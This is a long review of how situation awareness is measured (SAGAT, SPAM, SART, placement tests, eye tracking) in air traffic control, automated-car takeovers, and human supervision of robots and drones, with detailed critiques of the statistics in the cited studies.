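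The statistical threshold was also lenient, since the stepwise regression kept any predictor with a p-value below .15 instead of the usual .05. Each SAGAT model had eight candidates, two SAGAT scores and six workload ratings. Four of the workload ratings were nearly interchangeable, so there were perhaps five separate candidates. Even if none of the five had a real relationship with performance, at least one would pass the threshold about 56% of the time. Durso and colleagues adjusted the 74% for the number of predictors in the final model, but not for the candidates the regression rejected.

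The results also show signs of instability. Higher mental demand was associated with a worse expert evaluation in the SART scenario but a better one in the SPAM scenario. The report is also inconsistent about effort, the third predictor in the SAGAT model for remaining actions. According to the text, controllers who reported less effort left fewer actions undone, but the regression table shows the reverse.

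Differences between scenarios may explain some of the pattern too. The researchers rotated the three measures across three scenarios, so the controllers did not all use SAGAT with the same traffic. Two scenarios had 20 aircraft and the third had 26. An expert judged them about equally complex, but the one with 26 aircraft could still have left more actions to finish, and its questions about the present might have been easier.

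Some other evidence suggests that awareness of the future deserves separate attention. In the 1995 chess study by Durso's team, questions about the current position distinguished good players from novices, but only questions about the future of the game distinguished masters from intermediate players.

Attention to the present may have benefits that the count of remaining actions does not measure. When the controllers worked with an assistant, those who had answered more SAGAT questions about the present caught more of the planted errors, though the relationship was only marginally significant. A controller who concentrates on the present might therefore move traffic less efficiently but notice more mistakes. If so, careful controllers would score better on a SAGAT test made up mostly of questions about the present, and efficient controllers on one made up mostly of questions about the future.

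### Why well-informed people can perform badly

Even a perfect measure of awareness would not predict performance perfectly, because people can understand a situation and still fail to deal with it. Moens and colleagues cite a review of studies in sport that found SAGAT scores did not significantly predict performance, perhaps because physical ability matters so much, as when a goalkeeper knows where the ball is going but cannot reach it.

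People can also protect their performance when their awareness is poor. A controller who feels they are losing track may ask a neighbouring sector to hold some aircraft back until things calm down. The controller would score badly on SAGAT but keep every aircraft safely separated. The held aircraft would be delayed, but an experimenter interested only in safety might not measure delays.

Good performance can also make it easier to stay aware. A controller who resolves conflicts early has fewer to keep track of later, and so may answer more questions correctly. Some of the average correlation of .26 may therefore come from performance improving awareness. If so, a display that raised awareness would help performance less than the correlation suggests.

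The choice of performance measure also limits the correlation. In Durso's study, the expert's evaluations and the counts of remaining actions were almost unrelated in three of the four scenarios where the researchers collected both. If two performance measures are completely unrelated, an awareness score that correlates at .8 with one can't correlate at more than .6 with the other. An awareness measure may therefore predict performance poorly because the experimenter picked an outcome that depends on something other than awareness.

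These explanations are all reasonable, but together they can account for almost any result. According to Endsley's theory, awareness makes good performance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Critics worry that a theory this flexible can't fail a test, because a strong correlation supports it and a weak one can be explained away. Researchers could reduce this problem by stating their predictions in advance, for example that knowledge of coming conflicts will reduce losses of separation by a certain amount but not affect how quickly controllers accept new aircraft. A weak correlation between that knowledge and losses of separation would then count against either the theory or the measure.

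### How much rests on one reviewer

Moens and colleagues searched five databases and screened 2,254 records to find their 14 reviews, which described 38 ways of measuring situation awareness. Despite this broad search, the evidence they present for SAGAT's validity comes from Endsley's own two reviews, and they acknowledge that this raises a question about whether the evidence is independent.

They think the concern is smaller than it might seem because Endsley's reviews summarize more than 200 studies by many different researchers. This makes it unlikely that one person's preferences biased all the underlying data towards SAGAT. But Endsley chose which studies to include, which differences the studies should have found and which correlations to average. Bakdash and colleagues found no clear rules for including studies in the 2021 review, and they could not reproduce some of its results from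 Endsley's own data.

Moens and colleagues did check the quality of the reviews, and both of Endsley's scored at least 5 out of 7. But their checklist might not have caught these problems. They left out its question about the precision of the results because they considered it relevant only to reviews of interventions.

Bakdash and his co-authors independently checked the link with performance and found it weaker than Endsley reported. They did not recalculate the sensitivity figures, so the claim that SAGAT detects differences better than SPAM still rests mainly on Endsley's count. A better test would compare the size of the differences the two methods find, preferably in experiments that use both to evaluate the same displays.

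## Measuring drivers' awareness in automated driving

Most experiments with SAGAT, SPAM and SART test people who have been following the task from the start. A driver who takes back control from an automated car may begin with almost no awareness of the road and have only a few seconds to build it.

Conditionally automated cars can drive themselves in some conditions while the driver reads or writes messages. When such a car reaches a situation it can't handle, such as roadworks, it gives a takeover request, usually a sound and a message on a display. The driver then has to look up, work out what is happening and take control. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) calls this driver the "user in charge".

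In *Situational Awareness in the Context of Automated Driving*, Schwindt, von Graevenitz and Abendroth (2023) note that earlier studies generally assumed a time limit of about eight seconds for drivers to take over control. In a 2013 simulator study by Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up from their other activity about half a second after the request to take over, on average. They had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds but checked the mirrors after about 3, so a driver can be ready to steer before knowing where it is safe to go.

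The short time drivers have to take over makes all three methods difficult to use. A SAGAT freeze at the takeover request measures what the driver knows before acting, but it interrupts the manoeuvre. Answering a SPAM question uses some of the few seconds available. A SART rating doesn't interrupt the takeover, but drivers give it after they know whether they crashed, which can influence the rating.

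### Queries about the road

Queries for a takeover on a motorway can cover all three levels of awareness.

| Level | Example | Why the driver needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where are the nearby cars? | Swerving could hit one |
| 2 | Which car is closing on you, and which lanes do the roadworks block? | The driver has to decide whether to brake or change lanes |
| 3 | Will the gap in the left lane still be there when you reach it? | A lane change takes several seconds |

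Schwindt and colleagues collected queries from earlier studies and found 56 pieces of information that an experimenter could ask about at roadworks, such as the number of workers, and 62 at the scene of an accident, such as the colour of the crashed cars. If the experimenter simply adds up the correct answers, a question about the colour of a billboard counts as much as one about what the car in front is doing.

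To correct for this, the researchers had 78 people read a description of each scenario and rate how much each item mattered for a safe takeover. They then tested 32 drivers in a simulator. The drivers typically got 71% of the most relevant questions right in both scenarios, but only 43% of the least relevant ones at the accident and 14% at the roadworks. A low total score may therefore be partly due to drivers sensibly focusing on the most relevant items.

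Instead of asking separate questions, researchers can have people place the surrounding cars on a map, as Gugerty did in his driving experiments. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) refined this method in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*. Their participants placed each car they remembered on a view of the road from above and marked whether it was slower than, faster than, or the same speed as their own. A computer then paired the placed cars with the real ones to minimize the total distance between them, and used that total as the position error.

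This score is easy to calculate, but it can rate a more serious mistake as the smaller error. Suppose a car is 30 metres ahead in the driver's own lane, and lanes are 3.5 metres wide. One driver places the car 30 metres ahead in the next lane, for an error of 3.5 metres. Another places it in the correct lane but 45 metres ahead, for an error of 15 metres. The first driver gets the better score but wrongly believes that their own lane is clear.

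Leaving out a car can add just as little to the error, because the computer pairs the missing car with one that the driver did place. If two cars are side by side ahead and the driver remembers only the one in the next lane, the forgotten car adds 3.5 metres. The researchers counted the cars separately, which would show that a car was missing but not that it was the car the driver was about to hit. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not very sensitive to cars in the wrong lane. Gugerty gave sideways errors more weight, which helps, but someone has to decide how much more.

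### How long drivers need

Lu and colleagues used the placement test to measure how quickly people can form a picture of the traffic. They showed 34 people 24 animated clips of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, participants reconstructed the final moment.

| What people reported | How it changed with viewing time |
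|---|---|
| Sideways position | Better after 3 seconds than after 1, with no clear improvement later |
| Number of cars | Most of the improvement came within 7 seconds |
| Overall position | Improved up to about 12 seconds |
| Relative speed | Still improving between 12 and 20 seconds |

Because some traffic is easier to remember, the researchers also showed two groups clips that ended at the same moment but started at different times. The group that saw the longer clip judged speeds better in 23 of the 24 situations, so easier traffic is unlikely to explain the benefit of longer clips.

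In a 2020 paper, Lu, Happee and de Winter wrote that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. This single figure obscures differences between kinds of knowledge. Drivers may have needed more than 7 seconds even to judge the number of cars. Their scores on this measure improved between 7 and 20 seconds by about half a standard deviation of the differences between each person's scores. In a study of this size, that improvement would normally be statistically significant, but it fell short only because the researchers set a stricter threshold to allow for making 15 comparisons.

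The 20-second figure for speed also needs careful interpretation. The other cars' speeds differed from the participant's by at most 2.5 metres per second, and some by only 1.25. At the smaller difference, a gap of 50 metres shrinks to about 41 in seven seconds, which is hard to see. A stopped car would be much easier to notice, because a driver at the speed used in the clips would approach it at 28 metres per second. Drivers may therefore need 20 seconds to learn which cars are slowly getting closer, but much less to notice an emergency.

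In other ways the experiment probably made the task too easy. Participants were young, came from an engineering university, and knew that they would have to reconstruct the traffic. They had not been looking at a phone beforehand, and none of the cars changed lanes or braked. The researchers discarded the results of two people who had used their hands and fingers to remember the cars, which shows how far a placement test can encourage memorizing for its own sake.

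Tests of whether drivers look for hidden dangers have had similar results. *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control* (2016) compared drivers who took over 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a possible hazard with drivers who had been in control throughout. According to Lu and colleagues, drivers taking over needed at least 8 seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as those who had been driving throughout.

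The clip experiment also shows why a car can't just rely on its driver to say whether they are ready. Participants' ratings of whether they had had enough time rose more consistently with clip length than any accuracy score did. But people who felt they had had enough time were not significantly more accurate than those who did not, although a study of about 30 people could have missed a modest relationship.

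### Freezing the takeover

Schwindt and colleagues tried to measure awareness and takeover performance in the same run. The simulated car drove itself for about ten minutes while participants read on a phone or tablet. It then issued a takeover request with a countdown. Shortly before the countdown ended, the researchers froze the simulation and asked 21 questions, which took up to six minutes. They then restarted it, and participants had to deal with roadworks or an accident.

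The researchers relied on Endsley's earlier finding that a freeze of this length does not affect performance. But Endsley's pilots already had a picture of the situation, and lack of time was not their main problem. A driver who has just looked up gets several extra minutes to think about the traffic, and a question about whether a lane change is necessary suggests what to think about. This probably makes the takeover easier than it would be without a freeze.

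Participants had also practised the whole procedure, so they knew that questions would follow a takeover request. SAGAT normally freezes the simulation at random times so that participants can't anticipate the questions, but this doesn't help when the experimenter always wants to measure awareness at a takeover. Experimenters could let some requests pass without a freeze, so that drivers wouldn't know when to expect questions, but this would need more runs.

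*Using Eye-tracking Data to Predict Situation Awareness in Real Time* (Zhou, Yang and de Winter, 2021) reports that Köhn and colleagues considered SAGAT for a takeover experiment but decided against it because they worried that the interruptions would bring drivers back into the task. This would counteract the loss of involvement they wanted to study.

In Schwindt and colleagues' experiment, total SAGAT scores did not correlate with takeover performance, and weighting the answers by relevance did not change this. The freeze may have helped less aware drivers catch up. But with 32 people, the study had only about a 30% chance of detecting a correlation of .26, the average in the largest meta-analysis of awareness and performance.

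Some individual questions did seem to be related to performance. Drivers who knew that there was a car beside them at the accident took over sooner, while those who knew the speed limit took over later. These results are easy to explain but may be due to chance. The researchers report seven significant correlations, but with 21 questions, eight measures of performance and two scenarios, they could have tested up to 336, of which about 17 would be significant by chance.

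Taking over sooner is also not clearly better. In both scenarios, drivers who took over sooner braked harder. A sudden stop may reflect good awareness of a hazard or an attempt to make up for not knowing what is happening.

To keep the questions from affecting the takeover, an experimenter can end the run at the freeze and measure performance in separate runs without questions. This works for comparing two displays, but makes it harder to tell whether a driver who knew more in a particular takeover also handled it better.

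### Live questions and later ratings

SPAM is poorly suited to measuring awareness during the takeover itself. The air traffic controllers in Durso's study took almost 10 seconds to accept a question and about 4 more to answer it, which is longer than many takeovers last. Even if the driver doesn't have to accept the question first, a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about 110 metres in the 4 seconds it takes to answer. A slow answer might also mean that the driver sensibly braked before answering.

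Experimenters can instead ask questions while the car is still driving itself. The answers may show how much people keep track of the road under automation, but questions about the traffic also give them a reason to look up. McGowan and Banbury tried to isolate this effect in their driving studies. In a takeover experiment, such questions could make drivers better prepared than they would be on an ordinary journey.

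Asking drivers questions after the takeover doesn't interfere with it, but they are then answering about an episode that has ended. In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) used this approach with 15 drivers in a simulator adapted from the console of a surgical robot, which shows the scene only to someone whose head is inside it. Participants kept their heads out and typed a message on a phone while the simulated car drove for 40 to 60 seconds. An alarm then sounded, and they got control three seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian.

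The pedestrian stepped into the road in two of the four scenarios and stayed on the pavement in the other two, where the alarm was false. Someone who braked every time would therefore respond wrongly in half the scenarios, and the researchers told participants that unnecessary braking would be penalised. This makes performance a better guide to awareness than if every alarm were real. But all four scenarios took place at the same spot, so participants could learn where to look.

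The researchers describe part of their method as a freeze probe, but participants filled in the questionnaire after each scenario. By then they knew whether the pedestrian had stepped out and whether they had hit anyone. Someone who noticed the pedestrian only at the last moment could still describe them accurately.

Ratings given after a takeover have the same problem. *Retrieving vehicle control after automation* (Hueting, 2013) compared SAGAT and SART in a simulator where drivers had to respond to critical situations after automated driving. Drivers had fewer accidents when they had more time. Only SART correlated with how critical the situation was and with the number of successful takeovers.

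This could mean that SART measured awareness better than SAGAT, but outcome bias could have produced the same result. Suppose 20 drivers get three seconds and 12 of them crash, while another 20 get seven seconds and 4 crash. Everyone who crashes rates their awareness at 10 and everyone else rates it at 20, regardless of what they knew. The average rating is then 14 in the first group and 18 in the second. The ratings would correlate with both the time available and success, even though they reflected only whether each driver crashed.

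Comparing drivers with the same outcome can test whether SART reflects more than that outcome. If it does, drivers who avoid a crash should still give higher ratings when they had seven seconds to take over than when they had three. Even then, the SART formula subtracts demand, so a less hurried takeover could raise the score even if drivers knew no more.

### How much depends on the measure

*Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, by Capallera, Angelini and colleagues, reviewed 37 articles on car interfaces and found that SAGAT and SART were the most common measures of awareness. If Hueting's result is typical, the choice between them could determine whether a new interface appears to work. An interface might raise SART ratings only because it prevents crashes, without changing SAGAT scores.

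*Driver Situation Awareness for Regaining Control from Conditionally Automated Vehicles* (Tan and Zhang, 2024) reviewed 34 experiments and identified 23 factors that may influence a driver's awareness in a takeover. It grouped them into features of the task or system, the traffic situation, the driver, and whatever else the driver was doing. Two experiments that disagree may also differ in many of these factors, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of how they measured awareness.

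Tan and Zhang consider self-ratings practical but prone to outcome bias, and they warn against using takeover performance as a substitute for awareness. Physiological measures don't interrupt driving, but eye tracking measures only perception.

Some newer experiments combine methods. Zhou, Luo and Kaner (2025), in *Exploring the impact of display types of information about autonomous driving*, tested three head-up displays, which project information into the driver's view of the road, with 18 young drivers. They used eye tracking and a SAGAT test with only two questions for each level of awareness, so lucky guesses could strongly affect the scores. *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025) reports two studies of how drivers' awareness and mental state vary with the time available and the position of the display. It proposes takeover warnings that adapt to the individual driver, which would require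 estimating the driver's state during the journey.

### Predicting answers from gaze

Researchers can't pause real traffic to question a driver, but a car can track the driver's eyes. Zhou, Yang and de Winter therefore trained a model to predict people's performance on a placement test from their eye movements.

The study used data from 32 people who had each watched 33 clips of motorway traffic lasting 1 to 20 seconds. In 16 of the clips, a car braked hard and stopped ahead. After each clip, participants chose how to respond and then reconstructed the traffic. The researchers combined the errors in number, distance and speed, weighted equally, into a score from 0 to 1. Their model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The best version that used only eye tracking had nine inputs, including the number of times people looked at the rear-view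 mirror and their average pupil size.

The new model's predictions correlated at .719 with the actual scores, compared with .361 for a simple linear model. However, its root-mean-square error, an average that gives extra weight to large errors, was only 4% lower (.121 compared with .126).

These figures are hard to reconcile. If the linear model's two figures are right, a well-calibrated model with a correlation of .719 should have had an error of about .09. The researchers ran the two models in different software, which may have calculated the correlations differently. It is therefore probably safer to compare the errors, which suggest a small gain.

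The model's predictions may partly reflect how long people had been watching. Someone who watches for 20 seconds has time to look at the mirror more often than someone who watches for one, and people scored worst after the one-second clips. When the researchers gave the model every available input, clip length was the most important. A car can already measure the time since its takeover request, so an eye tracker is useful only if it can distinguish between the awareness of drivers who have had the same amount of time.

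The evidence that more frequent glances indicate better situation awareness is weak. In the 2017 clip experiment, people who glanced at the mirrors more often per second did not reconstruct the traffic significantly better, though only 21 people had usable eye-tracking data. *Modelling the dynamics of driver situation awareness* proposes the number of fixations per second as a live measure. Unlike a total, a rate does not automatically grow with time, but it can be ambiguous. People glanced at the mirrors less often the longer they watched, so a low rate could mean that a driver has finished searching or has not begun.

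The model may also be less accurate than reported for drivers it wasn't trained on. The researchers trained it on nine tenths of the data and tested it on the rest, repeating this until each tenth had been used for testing. They don't mention keeping each person's clips together. If the same people appeared in both the training and test data, the model could have used average pupil size to identify individuals who usually did well, which would not work for anyone outside the training data.

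Even a model that predicted placement test scores perfectly would reproduce the test's faults. The score gave the stopped car no more weight than any other, and people who looked at the road ahead more often tended to score lower, probably because they looked at the mirrors less. A car using this model might classify a driver as unaware for watching the vehicle they were about to hit. A score based on what the driver needed to know for the next manoeuvre would be a better training target.

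The meaning of a gaze measure also changes from study to study. Zhou, Yang and de Winter found that longer fixations went with better scores, perhaps because people were memorizing the cars. Zhou, Luo and Kaner treated shorter fixations as an advantage of one of their displays. Both interpretations can be right, since a longer look at a display may mean that the display is confusing. But a car would have to determine what the driver was looking at, and why, before it could treat a long look as a good or bad sign.

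### People who supervise from outside the car

Researchers used SAGAT with automated road vehicles well before conditionally automated cars were on sale. *Implementation of a situation awareness assessment tool for evaluation of human-robot interfaces* (2005) developed scenarios and questions for people supervising an autonomous vehicle through a computer interface. Two experiments refined the questions, and a third checked whether the test was sensitive enough to evaluate an interface. A freeze is less of a problem when people are only monitoring the vehicle, because it doesn't interrupt a manoeuvre.

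Remote operators watch the road through video and may have to help a vehicle that gets stuck. *Situation Awareness in Remote Operators of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) warns that earlier measures of drivers' awareness may rest on researchers' assumptions about what that awareness consists of. The risk is greater for remote operation because the job is new and there are few experienced operators to interview for a goal-directed task analysis. An operator who joins the video feed after a vehicle has stopped may first need to know why it stopped or whether the video is delayed, and queries written for a driver inside the vehicle would cover neither.

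## Measuring awareness of what a robot or automated teammate is doing

Agent awareness is a person's knowledge of an automated agent's state, reasons and next actions. A remote operator may see every car and traffic cone around a stopped vehicle and still not know why it stopped or whether it will move off by itself. Queries about the road won't show whether the operator knows these things about the vehicle.

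### Task, agent and teamwork

Endsley's *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023) sets out what people and AI systems need to know when they work together. Hildebrandt's *Governing the Transition to Action* (2026) summarizes this as three kinds of awareness: of the task, of the agent (its behaviour and reliability), and of the teamwork (how the person and the system coordinate).

Suppose a firefighter searches a damaged building with a robot. Awareness of the task includes knowing which rooms are full of smoke. Awareness of the agent includes knowing that the robot's camera works badly in smoke. Awareness of the teamwork includes knowing whether the firefighter or the robot will search the last room. Without that knowledge, the room may go unsearched even if the firefighter knows everything else.

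The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) explains why the division of work belongs in a test of situation awareness. People can learn a fixed division once in training, but if jobs move between person and machine during the task, they have to keep track of them as they do of anything else that changes. The report's list of what people may need to know about an AI system is a useful starting point for writing queries. It includes the system's goals, its progress, the validity of its data, its confidence and its projected actions.

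Improving one of the three kinds of awareness can also reduce another. A firefighter who watches the robot's display learns more about the robot but may miss a hole in the floor. Each kind therefore needs its own score, as each level does.

### The agent transparency model

The best-known guide to what an agent's display should contain comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, define transparency as a quality of the interface, namely how well it lets an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. Their model has three levels:

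1. What the agent is doing: its current state, goals and proposed actions.
2. Why it is doing it: its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account.
3. What it expects to happen: the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty.

These levels resemble Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection, but they describe the information on a display rather than what a person knows. An operator can ignore a forecast on the screen, or predict what a robot will do next without one. Showing all three levels therefore doesn't prove that the operator has reached Level 3 awareness.

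The levels also don't have to build on one another. Chen and colleagues point out that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning.

Making an agent more transparent should sometimes lower people's trust in it, for example when the display reveals that a robot is unreliable. The aim is for people to accept the agent's good suggestions and override its bad ones, so a rise in trust ratings is not evidence that they understand the agent better.

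A later version, in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, makes transparency two-way, so the agent also has information about the person. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)*, criticize most other frameworks for considering only one side. An experimenter could test the agent's side by reversing the usual scoring, asking the firefighter which room they are heading for and scoring the robot's stored estimate against the answer.

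### From the model to queries

For the search robot, the model suggests queries like these.

| What the query covers | Example | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot is doing | Which room is it searching? | The robot's task log at the freeze |
| Why | Why did it turn back from the corridor? | The condition that triggered the turn |
| What it expects | Which room does it plan to enter next, and how likely does it rate success? | The plan and estimate stored at the freeze |
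| What will happen | Will it get there before its battery runs out? | The simulation, run on from the freeze without intervention |
| Teamwork | Who is going to search room 6? | The current assignment of rooms |

The third and fourth queries can have conflicting answers. For example, the robot's software may estimate a 90% chance of reaching the next room because its sensors have missed debris in the doorway. A supervisor who knows only this estimate would score well on queries about the robot's plan but still let it get stuck, while one who also knows about the debris would have a reason to intervene.

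Queries about an agent are most informative when the agent is wrong. If a robot detects 19 out of 20 obstacles, a participant who assumes it detects all of them will be right 95% of the time without knowing anything about its sensors. Experimenters should therefore include enough of the agent's mistakes to distinguish participants who know what the robot has detected from those who only know which obstacles are in the building.

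The correct answer to a "why" query is easy to establish when a written rule made the robot turn back. It is much harder to establish when a neural network made the decision, because the reason on the display may not be what caused the turn. People could then be scored as correct for repeating a false explanation.

In 2020, Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah, roboticists then at MIT, proposed a framework for judging explanations of AI behaviour by the situation awareness they produce. Its three levels of explanation cover what the system did or is doing, why, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. A goal-directed task analysis identifies what users need to know, and SAGAT-style queries then test whether they have learned it from the explanations.

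Questions about what the robot would do in other circumstances are especially useful for testing. Suppose the robot's display reads "Turned back: floor wet." Asking why the robot turned back mostly tests whether people read the message, while asking whether it would have turned back from a dry floor covered in glass tests whether they understand what it responds to. The experimenter can find the right answer by rerunning the software with the floor changed, without relying on the message to be accurate.

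In the abstract of the talk *Supporting Human-AI Teaming*, Endsley separates transparency, which concerns the present and near future, from explanations, which mostly look back and build a lasting understanding of the system. A freeze is a good time to test whether people know what the system is doing and will do next. An experimenter can test their lasting understanding by asking about new cases after the task, when the questions no longer risk changing how people do it.

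### Two ground vehicles and one total

In *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface*, Dallas, Qiang and colleagues (2025) used queries to test whether reviewing a mission helps people supervise robots. Their 66 participants oversaw two simulated ground vehicles that mostly drove themselves. The vehicles slowed at caution signs and stopped for help at stop signs. Participants took over when necessary, corrected the vehicles' mistakes in flagging target objects, and counted items in pictures between these tasks.

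Everyone completed one trial, reviewed it with an experimenter, then completed a second on a new map. One group reviewed a replay that used colour to mark hazards and show when each vehicle was driving itself. A second group watched an ordinary screen recording, and a third heard only a spoken description.

The simulation paused five times in each trial. At each pause, participants answered three questions about each of the two vehicles, one for each of Endsley's levels, so the maximum score was 5 × 2 × 3 = 30. The average score rose from 22 before the review to 24 after it (p = .05).

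The evidence for the improvement may be stronger than that p-value indicates. The researchers describe a paired test, but the 130 degrees of freedom they report belong to a test that treats the scores from the two trials as coming from different people. If each person's two scores correlated at .5, a paired test would give a p-value below .01. But every group had a review, so practice alone could explain the gain.

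Scores improved by an average of 19% with the coloured replay, 10% with the recording and 20% with the spoken description, but these differences were not significant (p = .64). According to the abstract, the replay led to more improvement, but that fits only the 28 people who had started below average. Their scores improved by 72% with the replay, 22% with the recording and 42% with the description, and these differences were not significant either (p = .10).

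Percentages exaggerate gains from a low start. A 7-point gain is a 70% improvement for someone who starts at 10 points but only 30% for someone who starts at 23. If the three groups were equal in size and the low scorers were spread evenly among them, the people who started above average must have got about 20% worse after the coloured replay for the overall gain to be as low as 19%.

The researchers report only the total score, combined across awareness levels, vehicles and pauses. Someone who knew everything they needed to know about one vehicle and about half for the other would score 22, the same as someone who knew almost three quarters for each. The first person might miss a call for help from the neglected vehicle. Separate scores for each vehicle would have shown this difference, and scores by level would have shown whether the review helped people understand the vehicles or only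 notice what they were doing.

### A robot dog seen through a headset or on a phone

In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC?*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) measured the levels of situation awareness separately and asked about both the robot and its surroundings. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot in a cluttered room that simulated a disaster site. The robot searched for stations where it needed human help, and participants walked to each one and did a word puzzle.

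Half of the participants used augmented reality, which overlays graphics on the user's view of the real world. Their glasses marked the robot's position, even behind furniture, drew its planned path on the floor, and showed a small map in the corner of the view. The others got the same information from a map on a phone. They wore the glasses too, so that both groups had the same restricted view.

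The researchers froze the task three times while participants walked between stations, and each time asked three questions about the robot and three about the surroundings. The first freeze came just after a remote-controlled car had crossed the participant's path.

| | Robot | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where was it relative to you? | In what direction was the car moving? |
| Comprehension | Was the distance between you and the robot increasing or decreasing? | Was the car moving toward your path? |
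| Projection | Could the robot collide with you if you stood still? | Would the car cross ahead of you or behind you? |

Augmented reality helped only with perceiving the robot. Almost all of this advantage came from the first freeze, when 13 of the 15 people with augmented reality knew where the robot was, compared with 7 of the 15 with phones. Augmented reality did not clearly improve comprehension or projection of the robot's movements, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the nine questions about the surroundings.

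Even the one positive result is fairly weak. The researchers' test gives p = .02 for the first freeze, but an exact test, which suits groups this small better, gives about .05. They also tested the robot perception question at the other two freezes, so one result like this could easily be luck. When they analysed all the robot questions together, the advantage in perception was not quite significant (p = .065).

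The other two freezes were less informative. The researchers thought the robot perception question was too easy at the second freeze, and the robot was close enough to hear at the third. At least 11 of the 18 questions had only two natural answers, so lucky guesses may have hidden real differences. Some questions also gave information away. For example, asking whether the participant's path led under "the obstacle" revealed that there was one.

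None of the questions were about why the robot was doing something. The comprehension questions were mainly about distances and directions, which loosely fit Endsley's Level 2 but are not the reasoning described in the agent transparency model. The experiment therefore can't show whether either display helped people understand the robot's decisions.

Augmented reality may not have improved awareness of the surroundings because people using it looked at the room about as much as people using phones did. Eye tracking showed that phone users spent 65% of their looking time on the screen, while augmented reality users spent 35% on the small map and 28% on graphics overlaid on the room. Both groups spent about 30% on the room itself.

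The researchers also conclude that faster eye movements fully explain the better perception of the robot, but in their own figures, eye speed accounted for only about a third of the advantage. The remaining two thirds was not statistically significant, as expected with a single question and eye-tracking data from only 28 people.

People wearing augmented reality glasses were somewhat more confident that they would notice unexpected changes around them (p = .09), but they did no better on the questions about their surroundings. If the difference in confidence is real, an experimenter who used only self-ratings might have wrongly concluded that the glasses made people more aware of their surroundings.

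### Whether showing more reasoning raises awareness

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments that compared less transparent agents with more transparent ones. Nine measured situation awareness. Some found that transparency improved it and others found no effect, but none found that it made awareness worse.

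Adding an autonomous squad member's constraints and uncertainties to a display improved comprehension and projection. Adding the agent's reasoning and projected outcomes also helped in a task that combined a crewed helicopter with uncrewed aircraft. But other experiments with a squad member found no effect. In another case, a robot already announced what it saw and did, such as turning left because of an obstacle. Adding that it was turning to avoid a collision didn't help, presumably because people could work that out themselves.

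Gyrd Skraaning and Greg Jamieson's experiments with licensed nuclear operators suggest that messages about what automation is doing improve awareness only when they also explain what has failed and why. However, the researchers measured this with SART, in which people rate how much information they received and how good it was. More informative messages could raise those ratings directly, even if the operators knew no more about the plant.

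In another experiment in the review, transparency improved SAGAT scores but not SART ratings. Because the result can depend on the measure, studies that used different measures are hard to compare. Most of the experiments tested students or members of the public, and some had as few as 10 participants.

Another limitation is that all 17 experiments added information cumulatively, so the most transparent display also showed the most information. If adding forecasts to reasons brings an improvement, the cause could be the forecasts, their combination with the reasons, or the greater amount of information. Chen and colleagues hold that the levels need not be cumulative, so an experiment should also test actions and forecasts without the reasons.

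Only two experiments in the review found the increase in workload that Chen and colleagues expected from giving people more information. In one, people looked at the display for longer at a time. In the other, workload ratings rose mainly for physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra reading. The remaining experiments that reported workload found no change or a reduction, perhaps because people no longer had to work out for themselves what the agent was doing.

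A display about the agent may instead impair performance on the rest of the task. In one of the nuclear experiments, separate displays showed what plant-wide automation was doing. The operators reported no extra workload, but they detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked its state less often. Such a display can evidently draw attention away from what the agent controls, and a workload questionnaire may not reveal this.

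The review concludes that transparency is promising when people supervise an agent or respond to its proposals, which seems fair if "promising" doesn't mean "reliable". Chen, Barnes and colleagues report more consistent benefits from their own experiments, but these benefits are for performance, which can improve even if awareness doesn't when the display makes the right choice obvious.

In a later experiment, *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional ship navigators interpret information from a system that avoids collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected awareness and performance in this setting but not workload.

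### What SART can support with drones and swarms

Some studies of drones, swarms and software teammates use SART, alone or with queries. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) used both, so its results show what SART leaves out. Six experienced pilots supervised simulated drones inspecting buildings, in fleets of 5, 10 and 15. Each seven-minute session froze three times for questions about the mission and the drones, and the pilots filled in SART at the end.

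The drone questions closely followed the agent transparency model. They covered how many drones had stopped working automatically, what had caused each stoppage, and how many more were likely to stop in the next minute.

| Average score | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission: perception | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Mission: comprehension | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Mission: projection | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
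| Drones: perception | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Drones: comprehension | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Drones: projection | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| SART | 7.67 | 6.10 | 4.83 |

SART scores fell steadily as the fleet grew. The query results are more specific and more useful to a designer. They suggest that pilots lost track of how many drones had stopped, and why, somewhere between 5 and 10 drones, although scores on those two questions were slightly higher with 15 drones than with 10. This loss of awareness fits poorly with the researchers' conclusion that pilots can maintain awareness with 5 to 10 drones. But with only six pilots, any of these differences could be due to chance.

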